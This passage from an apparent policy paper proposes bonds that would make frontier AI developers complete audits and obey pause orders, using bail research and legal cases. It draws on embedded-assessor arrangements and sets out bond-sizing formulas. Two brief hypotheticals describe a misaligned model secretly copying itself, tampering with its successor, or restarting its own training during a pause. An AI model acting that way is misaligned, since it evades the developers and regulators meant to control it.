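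Critics of the act have focused on crime. Tabor and Kapoor (2026), in *Three things to know three years later*, an article for the advocacy group Illinois Policy, pointed to an increase in new charges in Cook County, which does not measure whether defendants come to court. Better attendance data may be slow to arrive. According to the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice's *Accessing Pretrial Freedom*, a lawsuit filed in June 2026 challenges the state's failure to publish pretrial data that the act required it to publish more than four years earlier.

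In an earlier reform, Cook County's chief judge ordered judges in 2017 to rely less on money bail. The share of released felony defendants who missed court then rose from 17% to 20%, according to the Loyola study described in the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice*. But the order also kept hundreds of people out of jail, so some of the rise may have come from releasing people who were more likely to miss court.

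### Why the results differ

The findings conflict much less if the surety's work matters more than the defendant's stake. Bail agents were uncommon in Philadelphia, where defendants could pay a 10% deposit directly to the court, and Illinois had none. Studies of those reforms therefore could not measure what happens when agents stop reminding and pursuing people. In Helland and Tabarrok's study, defendants with an agent did best, and the agents' advantage was greatest in recapture, where pursuit should matter most.

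This doesn't explain why defendants who posted full cash bonds also came to court more often. They may have had more money at stake than people in Philadelphia, many of whom had put up a few hundred dollars or nothing. The difference may also reflect wealth, since anyone who can raise the whole sum is probably better off than the average defendant, and the matching did not account for income. The evidence is consistent with a large deposit improving attendance somewhat, but it doesn't establish that.

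### Lessons for audits and pauses

*Reminders and better scheduling should come first.* Developer D is unlikely to forget its audit, but the report could still be late because the auditor started in May or waited weeks for access to D's records. The agency could ask for a signed contract by 31 January and confirmation of access by 31 March, then send a warning a month before the 30 June deadline. These steps would cost far less than the $2.5 million in interest that D gives up on its deposit. For a pause, the agency could send the order to a named officer, who must confirm which systems have stopped. Otherwise a training run might continue only because the order went to the wrong office.

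*Much of the compliance will probably come from the guarantor's monitoring.* Like a full cash bond, D's deposit gives D something to lose, but it gives no outsider a financial reason to check on D or chase a late report. A surety would have that reason, if one were willing to take the risk. Without a surety, the agency would have to do the monitoring itself. This matters most for pauses, because the agency will notice if an audit report doesn't arrive but may not notice if D quietly resumes training. If D knowingly gives up $100 million to keep training, it has probably decided that the run is worth more than the deposit, much like the cash defendants who never came back.

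*The evidence does not establish that a larger sum produces more compliance.* Several older studies cited by Helland and Tabarrok found that higher bail went with fewer missed court dates. But Helland and Tabarrok's own comparisons of full cash bonds with deposit bonds were inconsistent. Cash had an advantage of 4.1 points in one and a statistically insignificant 1.5 points in the other. The Philadelphia results show that small sums can make no visible difference, but they are weak evidence about large ones.

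Officials may also tend to set bail or bonds too high. Ouss and Stevenson point out that a magistrate can face public criticism when someone released on low bail commits a crime, while nobody can tell when bail was unnecessary. An AI regulator would similarly be blamed if a developer with a small bond skipped an audit, but few people would notice if a needlessly large bond tied up a careful developer's capital.

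### From poor defendants to rich firms

None of these studies included firms, so their percentages can't be used to predict how often D would default. Some differences between D and the defendants suggest that money would work better on D. D has lawyers and compliance staff to track deadlines, and it can pay what it owes. The defendants also faced arrest if they missed court, so bail may have added little incentive to appear. The White House accord carries no penalty, so a bond on one of its pledges would not be added to a stronger threat.

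Other differences point the opposite way. Bail of $3,750 is an eighth of a year's income for someone who earns $30,000, while D's $100 million bond is only 0.5% of its yearly revenue. An eighth of D's revenue would be $2.5 billion. A company is also more likely than a defendant to weigh the loss of its bond against the cost of complying. Ouss and Stevenson raise the possibility that some defendants treat bail as the price of skipping court, and D could easily treat its bond as the price of noncompliance.

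The findings on reminders and monitoring probably carry over to AI developers better than any finding on amounts of money. Large organizations also miss deadlines, and they are more likely to meet them when someone is checking. How D would respond to a particular sum depends on what it stands to gain by defaulting, which bail research cannot measure.

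## Defining a missed audit and a broken pause

A judge can see at once whether a defendant is in court. The conditions of a compliance bond need to be almost as easy to check, because the authority would declare a forfeiture on the missed duty alone and hear excuses afterward. An audit condition can meet that standard if the drafter specifies exactly what must happen by the deadline. A pause is harder to check, because the developer must refrain for weeks from an activity that would mostly take place inside its own data centers.

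### What must happen by 30 June

The best deadline is tied to an event that an outsider can see, such as the arrival of a signed report at the agency. Developer D does not fully control that event, since the auditor writes the report. A drafter could require only D's part of the work, such as opening its records by 31 March, but D would then have no financial reason to care whether the auditor finished. Requiring delivery of the report puts the risk of a slow auditor on D, which can reduce that risk by hiring early and writing deadlines into the contract. If the auditor is late anyway, D can plead an excuse.

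The bond must also settle who may carry out the audit. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A bond could adopt that rule. Choosing individual staff is more delicate. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal safety tests under terms set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those concerns are fair, but a developer could use the same power to reject the most demanding auditors. The bond could give D ten days to object on any of those three grounds and let the agency rule on the objection.

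Access means more than use of the finished model. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An auditor therefore needs earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), records of how D monitors its models, and conversations with the people who run them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, gives priority to talking with staff. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

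The last term is obstruction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the companies that build them, ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* disclosed that any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. Under a bond, withdrawal would be the plainest form of obstruction. Refusing requests is subtler, but Transluce's agreement with OpenAI suggests how to prove it. Transluce can request more access during its work, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. An agency could use a dated log of this kind to check whether D had cooperated.

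Redacting the published report should not count as obstruction, as long as the agency receives the full version. A developer has good reasons to hide some details from rivals and attackers. But if the developer could also redact the agency's copy, the agency could not tell a real audit from an empty one.

### Taking part or passing

The argument for requiring D to pass its audit, rather than just take part in it, is that the public wants D to be safe. If the bond requires only participation, D gets its money back even if the auditor finds serious problems. A bond that depended on the result would give D a reason to fix problems before the audit.

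Auditors have no agreed pass mark. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. At a conference the following month, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that inconsistent methods made evaluators' results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence.

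Even experts with the same information can disagree about a result. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If D had to pass the audit, $100 million could depend on a disagreement like this, and a court might have to resolve it.

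Requiring D to pass the audit would also damage the audit. Any candid interview or embarrassing document could cost D the bond, so its lawyers would have a reason to supply as little as possible. Requiring D only to participate reverses that incentive, because D would lose the money by withholding the document.

For now, the bond should secure participation, and bad results should be left to fines, suspension orders and public pressure. The bond could also require the developer to respond to the findings by a set date, as with the 14-day repair plan in the FRONTIER Act. If evaluators later agree on tests that different teams can repeat with the same result, a drafter could add a few narrow tests to the bond's conditions.

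A short version for Developer D might read:

> By 30 June, an auditor on the agency's approved list will deliver to the agency a complete, signed report on whether Developer D followed its safety framework in the previous calendar year. D will give the auditor the models, records and staff listed in Schedule A within ten working days of each written request. D is in default if the report does not arrive by 30 June, or if D fails to meet such a request on time, alters or destroys a listed record, punishes an employee for helping the auditor, or ends the audit early. The auditor's conclusions do not affect the bond.

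"Complete" is the word most open to evasion. A friendly auditor could sign a five-page report on 29 June saying that it had run out of time. The agency should attach a list of questions and reject any report that leaves one unanswered without explaining what prevented an answer. Schedule A should cover every model above a stated size that D trained or used during the year. If it listed models by name, D could finish a new one in April and keep it out of the audit.

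### Bail conditions on conduct

A pause is most like a bail condition on what the defendant does while free, such as staying at home or committing no new crime, because a pause has no equivalent of a court date. Federal Rule 46(f) requires forfeiture after a breach of any condition of the bond, so a defendant who breaks one of these conditions can lose money even if they attend every hearing.

The defendant in *United States v. Dobadzhyan* (2017) committed another crime while on release. He had a $50,000 appearance bond and a $440,000 bond secured by real estate that he owned with his ex-wife and daughter. The trial judge forfeited $220,000, half of the larger bond, and forgave the rest because of the burden on the family. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the decision.

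The sureties fared worse in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Alrahib* (2024). Akrum Alrahib, a tobacco importer charged with evading excise taxes, was free on bonds totaling $2.5 million. An insurance company, Lexington National, guaranteed $1 million, and two individuals, George Antar and Martin Kerrins, had signed for the whole sum. The release conditions confined Alrahib to a friend's house, barred him from the tobacco business and prohibited him from breaking any law. He offered an employee $200,000 a year to hide in Mexico instead of testifying to a grand jury, and used the same employee to keep running the business.

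The sureties wanted their money back because Alrahib had never absconded. Antar and Kerrins added that they had not known about his conduct, and Antar argued that the government had spent nothing on recapturing him. The Eleventh Circuit let the government keep all $2.5 million. The bond made its signers liable if Alrahib violated "any" condition, and Antar and Kerrins had been present when the judge went through the conditions. His conduct had also led to at least six hearings and a second indictment.

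The court treated the bond as a form of liquidated damages, a sum that the parties to a contract agree on in advance so that nobody has to prove the actual loss. The test is whether the amount was reasonable when they signed. This part of the court's reasoning would help an AI agency, which would struggle to prove the loss from a week of forbidden training.

The sureties would have lost nothing on the same facts in California, which, like a number of other states, allows forfeiture only when the defendant fails to appear. The surety there guarantees only attendance, though a judge can respond to a new crime by raising bail or sending the defendant back to jail.

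The surety to keep the peace, an older device, chiefly governed conduct. English justices have used it since the Middle Ages, and Canadian courts still issue "peace bonds". A person who feared an attack could ask a justice to make the likely attacker post a bond, often with guarantors, that he would lose if he broke the peace within a set period. The justice could require this without a conviction, and the bond usually also required him to appear in court on a set day. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that violence or a threat would forfeit such a bond, but that fresh grounds for suspicion were not enough to forfeit the related bond for good behavior. Like a bond to keep the peace, a pause bond would name an act and a fixed term, and the developer would lose a set sum if the act occurred during that term.

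A breach of a conduct condition is harder to prove than a failure to appear. A missed hearing happens at a known time in front of a judge, while Alrahib's attempted bribe happened in private and was discovered through an investigation. A month with no reported breach does not prove that the defendant obeyed, since it may only mean that nobody checked.

They are also harder for a surety to accept. A bail agent can remind a client about a hearing and, if the client disappears, can often recover the money by bringing him back, but the agent can't undo a bribe. A surety for D's pause would need to know what D's computers were doing every day, and it couldn't undo a completed training run. D could delete the resulting model, but its researchers would remember what they had learned.

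### What a pause has to specify

Training is what people most often want to pause, and it is usually measured by compute, the number of calculations a training run uses. A compute threshold stops large runs while letting small experiments continue. But if the threshold applied to each run separately, D could stop just below it, save its progress and call the continuation a new run. The count should therefore include all the compute used to train a model and the earlier versions it was built on.

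The limit will also go out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a global mechanism to pause AI training, points out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. It suggests that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, using broad capability tests as a guide. Such revision is very important for a bond that stays in place for years, though it matters little for a 45-day order.

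A halt in deployment to customers is easier to check, because an outsider can try to use the product. Internal use is much less visible and may be more important. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model could set up an unauthorized copy of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor long before release. If the order covered only deployment to customers, D could withdraw the model from sale and still have thousands of copies working on its own code.

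Some work has to continue during a pause. D may need to run the suspended model to find out what is wrong with it, and must protect the model from theft. The order should list such work and limit the compute D may use for it.

The pause should start when a named official serves a dated notice, rather than when a model reaches some level of ability. Anthropic's August risk report shows the problem with an ability threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as stating that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. If a bonded pause began automatically at two, a developer in this position could avoid it by rounding down.

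The pause should end at an equally definite moment, when the order lapses or the agency lifts it. During the pause, someone has to certify that D has complied. D's officer can make a sworn statement, but an agency with no other evidence would be trusting the party with $100 million at stake.

### What embedded assessors can see and report

Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer, are the obvious candidates to check that statement. Dario Amodei proposed them in September 2026, partly to verify that developers were slowing down. Anthropic gave its first details in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The assessors' terms vary considerably. Apollo Research's terms are described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in the longer extracts collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz,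 2026).

| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its findings, without a company veto; Anthropic can redact information in preset categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions; nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
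| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning; selected safety tests and transcripts | Results on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

OpenAI also plans to let METR examine its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR could test checkpoints from that run and read the run's monitoring records.

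METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what an assessor would need to check a pause. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the same data for D, an assessor could compare D's training before and during a pause.

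The public would see much less. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic regards compute and training information as commercially sensitive. These terms are still better than the ones they replaced. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the company's internal version to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not redact anything.

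Access at OpenAI is narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

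These arrangements may work well for studying models, but an assessor who sees only selected checkpoints is unlikely to find an undisclosed training run. Transluce's six weeks would end before a 45-day order did. To verify a pause, an assessor would need to see all of D's large computing jobs, be free to speak to any employee, and stay until the order ended.

The assessor would also need to report to the agency, which matters more for a bond than the right to publish. A confidential statement of whether D had stopped would be enough. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a bond would have to add the agency as a recipient.

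Assessors may still hesitate to report a finding that would cost their host $100 million. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the four companies had affected its pilot, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The pressure on assessors would be weaker if the agency, rather than D, appointed the assessor and decided when the assignment ended.

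### What compute records can and cannot show

Evidence from computer logs is less likely to be biased by friendships with D's staff. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose reviewing logs of computing use and keeping a registry of advanced chips, so that inspectors know where the machines are and how heavily their owners use them. With complete logs, an inspector could estimate the total compute D had used and see whether a large cluster had kept running after the order arrived.

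A monthly review might find the evidence needed for a forfeiture, but it would come weeks too late to stop a training run. Regulatory proposals often mention training runs of 10²⁵ operations and computing clusters that perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster that fast would finish a run of that size in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Totals also don't show what the chips were used for. D might use the same chips to train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions with a permitted one or run safety tests. Inspectors could look at secondary signs, such as how much data moves between chips, but Al Ramiah and colleagues consider these too complex and variable to be the main trigger. Logs would also miss chips that D had rented through another company unless the registry covered them, and D could alter any log that it alone controlled. Compute records therefore work best as a check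 on the assessor's interviews and D's sworn statements.

### A sample pause condition

For a suspension order, the condition might read:

> Developer D and its affiliates will not train the suspended model or any model derived from it, offer these models to customers, or let employees or AI agents use them. These prohibitions begin six hours after the agency serves a suspension order on D's named officer and end when the order lapses or the agency lifts it. D may continue safety work that uses no more than 10²³ computing operations in total. Every week, D's officer and the resident assessor will each report to the agency on whether D has complied. D is in default if it does any forbidden work or denies the assessor the access needed to check.

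The order takes effect at once, but D has six hours to shut down its machines before the bond is at risk. The compute limit is illustrative and equals a thousandth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model. The draft leaves open whether D should pay if a model restarts its own training without instructions.

"Safety work" is the phrase most open to evasion. If D rewarded the model for finding flaws in software, it could record the exercise as a security test, even though the training would make the model better at hacking. The compute limit reduces the damage, but the agency should also approve each project in advance, with a written description and its own share of the limit. "Derived from" is also open to evasion, since D could train a new model partly on the old one's outputs and dispute how much they contributed. The bond should specify what proportion counts or ban such training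 outright during the order.

The access clause does the most to make the condition enforceable. If D locks the assessor out on day ten, the agency can declare a default from the assessor's dated report of the refusal, much as a court does when a defendant fails to appear. The agency does not have to prove what happened in the data center afterward.

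## Setting the amount

A bond deters a developer only if the developer expects to lose more than it gains by defaulting. The $100 million deposit used as an illustration in the earlier examples is about the right size for Developer D's audit but far too small for a 45-day pause. If breaking the pause could give D a decisive lead over its rivals, no sum D could raise would be enough.

### The basic rule

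Let G be what D gains by defaulting and B the size of the bond. D loses the bond only if the agency discovers the default and declares a forfeiture. Let q be the chance that it does both. D may then get some of the money back through a set-aside or remission, so let r be the share that D expects to recover.

If D complies, it gets its bond back and gains nothing extra. If D defaults, it gains G and on average loses B × q × (1 − r). Money alone therefore deters D when

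B × q × (1 − r) ≥ G, which means that B must be at least G ÷ [q × (1 − r)].

If D has a 50% chance of losing the bond and expects nothing back, for example, the bond must be twice the gain.

The idea comes from the economics of misconduct. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) considered requiring police and other enforcers to post bonds to discourage bribe-taking. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) modeled a worker who may shirk. If shirking is worth one unit to the worker and the employer catches it with probability p, the bond must be at least 1/p, or 100 units when the employer catches only 1% of shirkers. This is the rule above with G = 1 and r = 0.

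Bail suggests a different basis for the amount. In *The Bail System*, Landes (1974) argued that bail, as the price of release, should equal the harm and public cost of releasing one more defendant, minus what the community saves on jail. Under that approach, D's bond would depend on the harm from a default, and D could reasonably default whenever it gained more than the public lost. That might be tolerable for an audit report that is a week late, but it makes little sense for a pause, because the government has already decided that D must stop. The harm from an AI catastrophe is also much harder to estimate than D's revenue. Landes also discussed a bond that defendants get back only if they appear, which is closer to a compliance bond.

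### Developer D's 45-day pause

This example assumes that D takes in $20 billion a year, or about $2.47 billion in 45 days, and that obeying a suspension order would cost it 30% of that revenue. Ignoring the order would therefore preserve about $740 million. (Profit would be a stricter measure of the gain, but D has already paid for most of its chips and staff and would save little by stopping.) The example also assumes that q is 0.6, because D could hide a violation inside its own data centers, and that r is 0.2.

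The bond must then be at least $740 million ÷ (0.6 × 0.8), or about $1.54 billion. A $100 million bond would deter only violations that gain D up to $48 million, an amount D would make in three days.

If D could earn four percentage points a year more on the money elsewhere than the agency pays in interest, a $1.54 billion deposit would cost it about $62 million a year. That is 0.3% of its revenue, and D would pay it even if the government never issued an order. Both figures are sensitive to the assumptions:

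| Change in assumptions | Bond needed | Yearly cost at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.54 billion | $62 million |
| D preserves 10% of revenue | $514 million | $21 million |
| D preserves 60% of revenue | $3.08 billion | $123 million |
| 30% chance of forfeiture | $3.08 billion | $123 million |
| 90% chance of forfeiture | $1.03 billion | $41 million |
| D recovers nothing | $1.23 billion | $49 million |
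| D recovers half | $2.47 billion | $99 million |
| D recovers 99% | $123 billion | $4.9 billion |

The last row is plausible, since Stephen Ivers's father recovered $99,000 of his $100,000 bond. If developers expected such leniency, a bond of any realistic size would be useless.

Improving detection enough to raise q from 0.6 to 0.9, on the other hand, would save D about $21 million a year in capital costs, which would pay for a large team of resident assessors. Employers also seem to think monitoring is worth paying for. Dickens and colleagues found that explicit bonds were rare and that American businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security, although the simplest theory predicts that employers will demand huge bonds and spend almost nothing on monitoring.

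They considered several explanations, two of which matter for AI. Whoever holds a large bond has a reason to invent a default. Giving forfeited money to charity doesn't solve this, because an employer could still threaten to forfeit a worker's bond unless the worker accepted lower pay. An agency holding $1.54 billion could use the same threat to press D for concessions that the law does not require.

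Dickens and colleagues thought the most important explanation was that people hesitate to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion to the offense. If they were right, q and r depend partly on B. For example, if doubling D's bond to $3.08 billion led judges to return 60% of it instead of 20%, D would expect to lose the same amount as before, but its capital costs would double.

Mistakes by the agency also weaken the incentive, because D may lose money even if it obeys. With a 5% chance of a mistaken forfeiture, the bond would have to rise to $1.68 billion. D would expect to lose $67 million each time it obeyed an order, about as much as a bond of that size would cost it in a year.

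### Audits and decisive leads

Suppose D would gain $50 million by skipping its audit, mostly by saving staff time and avoiding embarrassment. With the same q and r, the bond must be about $104 million. A q of 0.6 is cautious here, since the agency will notice if no report arrives. If q is 0.95, the bond falls to $66 million. But obstruction is harder to spot than a missing report, and an agency that misses its own deadlines could still lose the forfeiture.

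The larger uncertainty is what the auditor would find. If D knows that an honest audit would expose a problem costing it $1 billion, skipping the audit is worth $1 billion to D, and a $104 million bond will not deter it. The bond works best on developers that expect an audit to find little wrong.

For a pause, getting ahead may be worth much more than 45 days of sales. Suppose D expects continued training to give it a decisive lead over its rivals, worth $50 billion. The bond would have to be about $104 billion, more than five years of D's revenue, and would cost $4.2 billion a year. If D could post only $5 billion, the bond would deter gains of up to $2.4 billion. Even a 2% chance of that lead adds $1 billion to the expected gain and raises the necessary bond from $1.54 billion to $3.62 billion.

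Money bail has a similar limit. Landes pointed out that the harm from releasing some defendants may exceed anything they could pay, in which case it makes sense to deny bail. For an AI developer, the counterpart to denying bail would be direct control, such as cutting off access to chips or putting inspectors in the data center. A bond could still discourage ordinary violations, but the government shouldn't rely on it when the developer believes the whole market is at stake.

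### What a bond adds to a fine

The FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty for defying a suspension order is $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over 45 days. That is $290 million less than D's assumed gain, even if D were certain to pay all of it. With a 60% chance of paying, D would expect to lose $270 million.

This makes the bond look better than a fine mainly because the bond is larger. A fairer comparison is between a $1.54 billion bond and a $1.54 billion fine, either of which D could afford. If D were equally likely to pay either one, and equally soon, both would deter D equally well, but the fine would be the better policy because it would not cost a compliant D $62 million a year.

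The bond makes collection faster and more certain because the agency already holds the money. If a lawsuit and appeals delayed payment of D's $1.54 billion fine by four years, the fine would be worth only $1.27 billion at the time of the violation, assuming 5% interest. If D also expected to negotiate a third off, the cost would fall to about $845 million. With a 60% chance of having to pay, D's expected loss would be $507 million, and D would be better off ignoring the order.

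A bond doesn't make the agency more likely to discover a violation, and Congress could achieve much of the same effect by setting higher fines and making courts collect them quickly. For a firm that can certainly pay, a bond is most useful where fines are collected slowly or, as with the White House accord, do not exist. The case for a bond is stronger when the firm might be insolvent by the time a fine is due.

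A bond can also supplement a fine. If D already expects to lose $270 million in penalties, the expected forfeiture has to offset only the remaining $470 million of gain, so a $979 million bond would be enough.

### Daily tranches

A bond forfeited all at once stops deterring D as soon as D has lost it. Suppose the agency discovers on day 3 that D is still selling access to the suspended model and declares the whole $1.54 billion forfeit. D can make another $690 million over the remaining 42 days with no bond left to lose. Dickens and colleagues recall George Stigler's general point that if the penalty for stealing $10 is death, a thief might as well steal $10,000. They suggest forfeiting a larger fraction of the bond for more serious misconduct.

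For a pause, the simplest way to do this is to divide the bond into 45 daily tranches of $34.2 million. If D violates the pause for three days and then stops, it forfeits about $103 million and keeps the rest. Each further day of violation earns D $16.4 million and puts another $34.2 million at risk. The bill's $10 million daily penalty is less than D's daily gain, so it would not give D a reason to stop even if D were certain to pay it.

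Equal tranches suit sales to customers, which bring in money steadily, but not training, because a fast cluster can complete a large run in about 28 hours. D could finish such a run and forfeit only two tranches, about $68 million. A drafter could instead make a third of the bond, $514 million, forfeitable on the first day of forbidden training and spread the rest over the other 44 days at $23.4 million each. Once the agency had caught D, D would be almost certain to lose each new tranche. Even if D recovered 20%, another day would cost it $18.7 million, still more than it would gain.

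The bond may also run out before the order expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and on the same assumptions it would need a bond of $3.08 billion. D should therefore have to replenish the bond within, say, five working days of any forfeiture, and increase it when a longer order begins. A developer that is already defying the government may refuse, so this duty needs its own sanction. An effective one would be to revoke the federal registration that the bill would require, because that would endanger D's whole business.

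The same sanction could make the bond much cheaper. If D posted a small sum all year and the full $1.54 billion only when an order arrived, posting the full amount for 45 days would cost it $7.6 million. But D might refuse to post the full amount when the bond mattered most.

### Does a bond put a price on default?

Critics can argue that a fixed sum would in effect permit default. D might treat $1.54 billion as the fee for ignoring a pause and stop seeing the pause as an obligation.

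*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence for this worry. The study followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks, and only counted late pickups for the first four. Six randomly chosen centers then began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late, and dropped the charge 12 weeks later. These centers averaged 8 late pickups a week before the fine, 16 while it was in force, and almost 19 after it ended. At the four centers without a fine, the average declined from 10 to about 8.

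Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine changed what parents believed. The contract did not cover lateness, so parents who were often late might have feared that the center would eventually expel their child. Once the center announced a fine, they could infer that nothing worse would happen, and they continued to believe this after the fine was removed. Parents may also have felt less guilty about keeping a teacher late once they were paying for it.

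The fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large one would probably have worked. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) suggests that the design of a penalty matters too. It examined after-school centers in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, where the penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff, so the study cannot show which feature caused the drop.

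In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues surveyed people online about a version of the Haifa situation. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and their moral views of lateness did not shift in the way the original explanation predicts. But people may not predict their own behavior accurately, so this is weaker evidence than a count of actual pickups.

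The objection is therefore strongest against a small bond with no further penalty beyond it. A pledge under the White House accord is currently backed by the company's reputation and by uncertainty about how the government would react to a breach. If a company posted $5 million against that pledge, its executives might conclude that losing $5 million was the worst that could happen, so it would be better to have no bond than one that small.

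For a pause, the bond should state that forfeiture does not end the duty to stop, and that the agency may still seek fines, prosecution and loss of registration. Tranches also help, because a developer that doesn't stop forfeits more money each day. For an audit that is a few days late, treating the bond as the price of delay may do little harm. The agency might be content to receive part of D's bond and a better report on 4 July.

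### Small developers

A uniform bond would be a serious barrier to smaller companies. The $1.54 billion that D needs for a pause is more than seven times the yearly revenue of a developer that takes in $200 million. The formula allows a smaller bond for a smaller developer, which usually has less to gain. With D's other assumptions, the pause bond is 7.7% of yearly revenue, so this developer would post $15.4 million.

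Proportional bonds can still burden firms unequally. If the smaller firm's net cost of capital is 12% instead of 4%, it pays $1.8 million a year, or 0.9% of its revenue, while D pays 0.3%. The agency could accept a lower bond from a small firm in return for closer monitoring, which raises q and so reduces the bond needed.

Revenue is also a poor guide to what some developers would gain. A research company might take in $10 million a year and spend $2 billion on AI development. At 7.7% of revenue, its bond would be $770,000, even though it might be training one of the most dangerous models in the world. If the bond were instead 7.7% of revenue or AI spending, whichever is larger, it would be $154 million. This estimate is crude, but it accounts for the expensive chips and researchers that a pause would leave idle.

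A workable scheme might have three tiers:

| Developer | Audit bond | Pause bond |
|---|---|---|
| Below the FRONTIER Act's "large" threshold | None | Only when an order is served |
| "Large" | 0.5% of revenue or AI spending | A small standing sum, increased to 7.7% when an order is served |
| "Very large", including D | 0.5% | 7.7% at all times |

The percentages come from D's example, so an agency would need better evidence before adopting them. Percentages are preferable to a fixed amount for each tier, because fixed amounts would give a company a reason to stay just below a threshold. The smallest developers would avoid the standing cost, but any that the government ordered to stop would have to find money quickly.

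### Legal limits on the sum

The main constraint on a bond is the Constitution if Congress imposes it and contract law if a developer offers it voluntarily.

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive bail and excessive fines. In *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court held that bail is excessive if it exceeds an amount reasonably calculated to ensure that the defendant appears, and that the judge must base the amount on evidence about that defendant. The trial court had set bail at $50,000 for each of twelve people charged under the Smith Act, which the government was using against Communists. The government's only evidence that they might flee was that four other people convicted under the same act had forfeited bail.

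The bail clause probably doesn't govern a compliance bond, because D is not an accused person awaiting trial. But a court might well find the reasoning persuasive. An agency should be able to show how it estimated D's gain and should let D contest the figures. It should not raise D's bond just because another developer defaulted.

The ban on excessive fines is a more direct threat. Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the government keep all the money, holding that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense.

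A forfeiture counts as a fine if it is even partly a punishment. The Court regarded deterrence as a traditional goal of punishment, so a forfeited compliance bond would probably count as a fine even if it were called a deposit. Congress could argue that the sum was liquidated damages, since the Court treats payments that compensate the government for a loss as remedial. But the formula above bases the bond on D's gain, not on the government's loss.

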